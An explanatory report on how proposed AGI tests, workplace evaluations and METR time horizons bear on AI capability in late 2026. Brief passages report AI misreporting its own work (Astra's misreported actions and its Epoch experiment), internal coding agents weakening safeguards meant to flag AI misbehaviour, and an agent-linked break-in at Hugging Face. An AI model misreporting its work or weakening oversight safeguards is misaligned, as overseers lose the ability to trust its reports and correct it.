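Other companies soon caught up. In November 2026, ARC Prize recorded 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The first ARC test, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids, lasted from 2019 until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5%. The second, harder test lasted from March 2025 until about the summer of 2026, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about half a year.

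### Other proposed tests of AGI

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the fact that researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. Its evidence on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test comes from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test asks whether a machine can create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. This may now be too easy, because developers struggle to explain almost anything a large language model produces.

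Several older proposed tests require the machine to have a physical body. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A language model cannot attempt this without a robot.

OpenAI reported that Astra's scores on tests of computer work and research ranged from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. AGI Society also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger, unreleased model had found the proof. Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check.

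The AGI Society also included ten tasks from a bet that Gary Marcus made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They grouped the tasks by the level of human skill required:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; master a new video game within hours.
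- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The best humans:** write a Pulitzer-caliber book; write an Oscar-caliber screenplay; make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robots.

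After Huang's announcement in September, Marcus said that Astra met only one or two of the ten, according to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, a short, anonymous news summary. The video game task looks closest to success, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier win in a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after that model's training data ended. Sol's knowledge of the earlier game in the series may have helped.

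The consultancy Forrester objects, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that several of these tasks describe superintelligence. This is fair, because hardly any human could win a Pulitzer or a Nobel Prize. A system could do all six of the easier tasks, which would be impressive for one person, and Brundage would still lose his bet. Forrester also accuses Marcus of changing the criteria for AGI after the fact, because he had helped to write a different definition. But he published the ten tasks before that definition.

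### Scoring a model like a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, defines AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts the tests that psychologists use on people, gives equal weight to ten broad mental abilities, and counts a score of 100% as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
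|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Neither model is current. The project's website still listed only these two in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relied on the scores in Hendrycks and colleagues. Given its results on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would probably do better at reasoning about new problems, but those results aren't enough to calculate its total score.

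The total score can also be misleading. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, but it would forget each day's work by the next day. The rise of 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because going from 57% to 90% might take a year and the last ten points much longer, or the reverse.

Human test batteries also rely on the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call general intelligence, or g. Because of this pattern, a few tests reveal a lot about a person. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, so a model's good results on some tests are a poor guide to how it will do on the rest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using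 psychologists' research on g.

Humanity's Last Exam covers a much narrower range at a much higher level. Specialists in many disciplines wrote its questions, which are very hard and have definite answers. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues described the exam (*Humanity's Last Exam*, January 2025). Astra reached 57.2% with tools, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). No individual human could come close to that across all the subjects. But the exam tests knowledge and reasoning on questions that somebody has already answered, and a model can do well without learning anything lasting from taking it.

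| Test | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Passed: the best models of three companies score above 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2%, with no agreed pass mark |
| Imitation game and Lovelace Test | AGI Society cites earlier GPT models and no result for Astra |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Undecided until the judges rule on the bet |
| Ten human abilities | GPT-5 failed with 57%; Hendrycks and colleagues had listed no newer model by August |
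| Coffee test | Out of reach for a language model without a robot |

Ratings on DeepMind's scale, which is broader than any of these tests, have lagged behind the models. Todd noted in *Do we already have AGI?* (April 2026) that even the 2025 update of the paper rated current systems Emerging, below Competent. That rating predates Astra.

### Whether present methods are enough

The cognitive gaps these tests show are central to the dispute over scaling. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that larger language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence and that AI needs "world models", according to OraCore's *Why Jensen Huang Is Wrong About AGI Being Achieved*. A world model is an internal picture of how things work that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. Most researchers who answered AAAI's question also doubted that scaling would be enough.

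From 2019 to 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more text with more computing power. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this barely helped on the first ARC test, and that models that answer without working through a problem still did poorly on it in March 2026. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. People who said that more text and computing power would fail were therefore right about that test, but people who expected large language models to stall were wrong, because the reasoning models are still large language models.

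Researchers at Google first got GPT-3-era models to reason step by step by changing how they asked the questions, and OpenAI later built the technique into its o1 model. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. If they are, present and new methods will become even harder to tell apart.

### The abilities said to be missing

**Learning continuously from experience.** Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks an intelligent system should keep learning from experience. A language model's internal numbers don't change during ordinary use, so it starts each new task with the same skills. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra partly makes up for this by keeping notes. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so long jobs get summarized, and OpenAI says repeated summaries can lose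 details such as why an earlier fix failed. Astra can keep those details in its notes and search the older text for anything the notes leave out.

Notes work well for facts and decisions but may work less well for judgement, which a good employee gains over years and often cannot put into words. ARC-AGI-3 offers little evidence on this, because each game is short and the next has different rules. Greg Brockman may be right that it does not matter how a system adapts, but he would need to show that a model with notes improves at a job over months as a person does.

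**Learning from little data.** Joscha Bach complains that models must take in the whole internet, but recent results show that a model can need a lot of data for training and then little to learn a new task. Astra needed an enormous amount of training data, but it learns a new game from about half as much play as the median human. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves in the game, not the earlier training, which Chollet's original definition of intelligence was meant to control for.

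Models' reliance on large amounts of earlier training may also limit where they learn well. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions, but much of management, teaching and politics lacks answers that a computer can check. Astra's later success at unfamiliar games weakens the claim that models cannot adapt to anything new, but all of those games had a clear way to win.

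Bach also told Musser that he objects to how much computing power models use for even the simplest query. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses on one ARC Prize game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. A system as wasteful as these models could still count as AGI under a definition that sets no limit on cost.

**Physical understanding.** Astra's game records are evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's view, that language models cannot build world models. The model invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves had to come next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what it saw.

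However, these worlds were made of colored squares with fixed rules, and the standard version of the test gives them to the model as text. Tidying a kitchen involves handling slippery plates and a drawer that sticks. The bet between Marcus and Brundage and the definitions used by Hendrycks and colleagues and by LEAP all leave out physical tasks. Good results on those tests are therefore almost no evidence about physical skill, and a definition of AGI that includes manual work requires evidence from robots.

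Ben Goertzel and Demis Hassabis both think AI systems lack **originality**. In spring 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* described innovation that changes a field as still well out of reach. Since then AI systems have proved famous conjectures, which takes originality, at least of method. Astra's shorthand was also new, though on a very small scale.

Hassabis's complaint that models cannot come up with an idea like the Riemann hypothesis is hard to test, because the value of a new question may become clear only decades later. Most scientists never ask a question as good as Riemann's, so a machine could lack that ability and still match the typical researcher. The ARC Prize Foundation is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

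### What a benchmark can establish

A score means less if the model has already practiced on similar questions. In one run on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to the colors that ARC uses, although the prompt contained neither the colors nor the name of the test. ARC puzzles were evidently in its training data. Even without the secret questions, developers can gain an advantage by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, checking the answers automatically and training on the successful solutions.

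The foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes practice less useful but cannot rule it out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. That explanation does not fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because every model gets the same few lines of instruction under the official rules.

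Even a perfect, honest score covers only the kind of task in the test. Suppose a model solves all 55 games, and treat them as a random sample from a much larger collection. A model that fails a fraction f of the collection would solve all 55 with probability

(1 − f)⁵⁵,

which is 5% when f is about 5.3%. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the model would fail no more than about one in twenty games of the same kind. The calculation gives no limit at all on how often it would fail at raising a child or running a restaurant.

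A model can do well on one test and badly on another, even when the same people designed both. In October 2026 a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC test, 78.1% on the second and 5.81% on the third. Anyone who took the first score as a measure of general intelligence would have greatly overestimated the third.

A low score can be more decisive than a high one, because a single clear failure refutes the claim that a system matches people at everything, and no number of successes can prove it. If the definition requires only most tasks, a critic would have to find failures across a large share of them. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI.

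A failed test also shows that an ability is missing only if the system people actually use would fail too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a test of unfamiliar games in July, in large part because the harness, the software running the model, kept erasing its reasoning. The score had looked like proof that the model could not learn such games.

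## How AI performs in real work

Most jobs lack the fixed rules and definite way to win of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but people still gave AI systems a lot of important work in 2026. Researchers at AI companies had agents write code and monitor training runs, mathematicians used models to work on famous problems, and Utah let an AI system prescribe medicine. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that about 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT every week. The results range from proofs of major conjectures to freelance projects that no client would pay for, and much of the difference comes from how easily someone can check the work.

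### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The most detailed figures concern AI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. In October 2026, the agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

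Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. OpenAI had updated its method since its previous report.

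That previous report, which OpenAI published in September under the same main title, explains the basic approach. An AI agent goes through records of researchers' sessions and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome the agent could not determine, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to a reply under *Research acceleration* on the forum LessWrong, the September figures came from a random 2% of conversations between January and July.

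Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably overrepresents tasks with a clear result, such as code that either runs or crashes. The success rate could be lower on tasks whose results are harder to judge. A classifier that relies on session records might also be misled by an agent that misreports what it did, a fault OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the delegated work in March to four tenths in October, with serving making up the rest (these shares are invented), the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47%. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement. In September OpenAI observed that researchers were delegating longer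 and higher-level tasks as the year went on, and harder tasks would lower the success rate.

The 46% is also a share of the tasks researchers delegated, not of all their research. Researchers seldom hand over work they expect an agent to botch, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

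Researchers still value the agents highly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, though part of the rise may reflect a move to more expensive models. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Yet the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

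Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Some of the ratings behind the 26% figure come from Claude itself. In an outside assessment in November, METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

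### Work judged by an employer's standards

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's staff graded the results against a list of requirements for each task, using the standards they apply to each other. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

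In the October round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would reject or send back every one of these pieces of work. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup had caused them. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, put so much information in the chart that readers would have struggled to get the point.

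Epoch published another round of results on November 17. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which limits how far a model can supervise itself. The best result was in analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

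Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, so its test keeps only the ones AI still fails, and "none on any task" understates what AI can do. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. The staff of one small organization also chose the tasks and set the standard, so another employer might well get different scores.

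Epoch has also tested agents on a much harder kind of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from an evaluation in which agents try to discover a new machine learning technique. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique gave. This is a high standard, since the published technique was a success and most human researchers who tried to invent one would not match it either. But the agents did far worse here than on the well-defined tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them.

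Freelance work is a broader sample of the economy. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that real clients had paid freelancers to do, and an agent succeeds only if human judges find that a reasonable client would accept its work. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, helped launch the index in October 2025. At launch, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were of poor quality, and 35.7% had missing or broken parts, such as videos that stopped short and empty folders. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still put the failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95%.

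That figure is older than Astra and Fable 5.2. Over a similar period the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100%, so the April result is a poor guide to what agents can do in December. Even a high score might not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and found their tasks too self-contained to show this. A freelancer in the index gets a complete brief and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants.

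The freelance marketplace Upwork tested AI agents on some of its simplest jobs. Agents working alone completed between 4% and 68% of them, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Feedback from a human expert raised the success rate but took considerably more time, and it never made the agents reliable on every job. Someone who uses an agent for such work therefore also needs an expert, which reduces the saving.

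### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

In the autumn of 2026, models of the same generation settled or helped settle some of the most important open problems in mathematics. AI had a part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The same month, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. The mathematician Gil Kalai reported the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in her field in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

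The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture and the main result on the Poincaré conjecture both passed verification in Lean, a programming language for proofs. An author writes every definition and step as code, and a small, well-tested program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. A proof with a gap or a sign error does not pass, however convincing it looks to a reader. People still have to check that the code states the theorem they wanted proved, but reading a statement takes much less time than reading a long proof.

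Cheap checking lets an unreliable worker do important work. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, a the cost of an attempt and c the cost of checking it. If someone keeps trying until an attempt passes, and each attempt has the same chance, then

expected cost of one good result = (a + c) / p.

Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a proof, and each attempt costs $50. If checking an attempt costs $1, a correct proof costs about $1,000 on average, which is cheap for a result that experts have sought for years. If an expert must spend two days on each check, at a cost of $2,000, the same proof costs $41,000. A low success rate therefore matters little in a field where checking is cheap, but can make the model too expensive to use where checking is costly. If the model can't solve a problem at all, the success rate p is zero and more attempts won't help.

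The check has to be strict as well as cheap. If it lets through a fraction e of the wrong answers and all of the right ones, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e).

If a worker is right 5% of the time and a reviewer misses one error in ten, about 66% of the answers the reviewer accepts will be wrong, because most of the worker's answers are wrong. If the reviewer misses only one error in a thousand, that share falls to about 2%. For a worker who is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who misses one error in ten accepts a set of answers of which only about 0.5% are wrong. An unreliable worker therefore needs a much better checker than a reliable one does, and the proof checker Lean is close to perfect.

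On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 math problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate would be too low for an employee, but mathematicians can ignore the failures and keep the proofs. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others that day.

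Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI used one of its models to improve the design of its own chip, Jalapeño. About a month before a deadline, the model had produced optimizations that the engineers knew were correct but did not yet understand. They chose to use the month to get more optimizations rather than read the ones they had. When they read the changes afterwards, they found several that had been on their own list but that they would never have had time for.

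OpenAI could take that risk because its engineers had written the chip design so that software could verify it. Brockman thinks using work nobody has fully inspected is acceptable with enough safeguards of this kind, but says people must still understand the systems they build and feel accountable for them. OpenAI also had Astra search the company's own running systems for security holes. These results can also be easy to confirm, because an engineer can try the attack and see whether it works.

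### Important decisions under supervision

No program can confirm that a doctor chose the right treatment, so in medicine the checking falls to people. Utah began a pilot on October 5, 2026 that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in stages:

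1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

These stages would catch common errors but could miss rare ones. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 cases without a mistake it could be as high as about 0.6% (both at 95% confidence). Much of the safety therefore comes from the choice of task. The system can select only from a short list of skin treatments, and a bad choice will rarely do lasting harm. Utah has already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, where a doctor has usually made the first decision to prescribe.

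Inside AI companies, people often supervise an AI's work through a single approval at the end. The Rundown AI describes how, at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. Such an approval is a useful check only if the engineer has the time and knowledge to judge the repair. As agents take on more work, each approval is likely to get less attention unless companies hire more reviewers or automate part of the checking.

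### What slow adoption shows

Businesses are adopting AI gradually. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. People who already use AI are using it more often. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use had more than doubled.

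The low figures are weak evidence that AI cannot do much, though some people read them as proof. There are several reasons to expect even capable AI to spread slowly. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. Utah's acne prescriptions needed the state's permission, however good the software was. And Brockman points out that for the past two years an agent could use most business software only through a purpose-built connector, which many programs lacked. He says Astra, which companies have had only since September, is the first model good enough to work through the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does.

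Companies also have to redesign jobs before they can use a worker with such uneven abilities. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that today's job definitions suit an economy without AI, and that employers have an incentive to split jobs into cleaner pieces. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right. An AI system succeeds at each of nine steps 99% of the time and at the other 25% of the time, so it completes the whole job about 23% of the time. If the employer gives the difficult step to a person who gets it right 95% of the time, the success rate rises to about 87%. The AI system hasn't changed, but someone had to find the weak step, redesign the job and train the person, which can take years.

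Slow adoption is some evidence about AI's capability. Hong and colleagues suggest that their 65% figure may explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores, since someone still has to find and fix every mistake. On this account, adoption is slow partly because the models are not good enough. But adoption could also speed up abruptly, because a task may stay with humans while AI slowly improves from meeting 65% of the requirements to 95%, then pass to machines after the last few points of improvement. Low adoption in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what the models of 2026 can do, and even weaker evidence about those of 2028.

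Wide adoption does not prove that AI is capable. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health because it is free, quick and always available, and few of them can tell a good answer from a bad one that sounds plausible.

### Checkable, supervised and unsupervised tasks

When a program can check the results, AI already does very important work, including some that no human had managed. In these cases, it only needs to succeed occasionally.

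AI does a great deal of useful work under human supervision, but the supervisor's time limits how much it can do. OpenAI's researchers get value from agents even though the agents fail at more than half of their longer tasks, because the researchers have the expertise to recognize failures. A small business that uses an agent to do its accounts may have nobody who can tell when the agent has failed.

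AI does worst when it works unsupervised. Epoch's tasks, the Remote Labor Index and Upwork's jobs all required finished work that someone could accept as it stood, and the agents mostly failed to deliver it. Some unsupervised agents also do things that nobody asked for. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI, EconoTimes reported. The Hugging Face break-in in July showed that such agents can also harm other companies.

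Most jobs mix all three kinds of work. An engineer writes code that a computer can test, makes designs that a colleague reviews, and decides alone what to work on next. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system that had to wait for a human check at every important step would not qualify, even if it could solve major open problems in mathematics.

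## What unreliability today implies about the date of AGI

Some people reason that AGI must be far off because the makers of AI systems say nobody should trust them with important tasks. OpenAI's warnings since 2022 do imply that each product fell short of some standard when the warning came. To get a date from that, a forecaster also needs to know how large the shortfall is and how fast it is shrinking. If AGI needs n more doublings of some measure of reliability, and each doubling takes d months, then

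wait = n × d.

A warning that an AI system is unreliable doesn't show how capable the system is or how fast such systems are improving. OpenAI could have given the same warning about a system that fails at nine tasks in ten or one that fails at one in fifty. METR's time horizons, which express an AI system's ability as the length of task it can complete, are the best-known attempt to measure both ability and its rate of improvement.

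### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version:

1. Skilled engineers and security specialists do each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
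2. An AI agent tries each task six times. Software scores the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. It has the form p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H50)^β), where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, H50. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

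The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The person in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

### The latest figures

METR re-estimated many of its results in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. Most of the figures below come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

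| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

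The longest horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), and every 89 days since 2024.

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. By May it was marking every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

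On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

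The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

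### From half the time to 99 times in 100

Few people would hand important work to an assistant that fails half the time. A simple model gives an idea of how much further an agent has to go. Suppose it has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P(t) = 2^(−t/H50).

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) in which an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length H50, a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long, and half as often again with each further H50 of length. He found that the model fitted METR's original data well. His explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

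In the model, the horizon for a required success rate q is H50 × log₂(1/q), where H50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times it. An agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

To reach a 99% success rate on eight-hour tasks, a model would need a 50% horizon of 8/0.0145, or about 550 hours. Growing from an eight-hour horizon to that length is a 69-fold increase, or 6.1 doublings. This would take about 24 months at four months per doubling, or about 43 months at seven.

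METR's curves fall off differently. METR originally measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18 instead of 0.32, so β in METR's formula is about 0.81. Extending that curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 0.36% of the 50% horizon, or 30 seconds for GPT-5. The table shows the wait under both models for an agent that now succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length.

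| Success rate required on the same tasks | Constant chance of failure: doublings | Wait at 4 or 7 months each | GPT-5's curve: doublings | Wait at 4 or 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 7 or 11 months | 2.5 | 10 or 17 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 11 or 19 months | 3.9 | 16 or 27 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 24 or 43 months | 8.1 | 33 or 57 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 38 or 66 months | 12.2 | 49 or 86 months |

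The best models have already passed this table's starting point for eight-hour tasks. If the working week reported for Astra means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be 7 to 13 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a successor to Astra would reach 99% reliability on eight-hour tasks between late 2027 and mid-2028, but only on the kind of software task that METR uses.

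### Neither curve is safe at 99%

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, so the 99% figures above are extrapolations from the part of the curve that METR can measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend.

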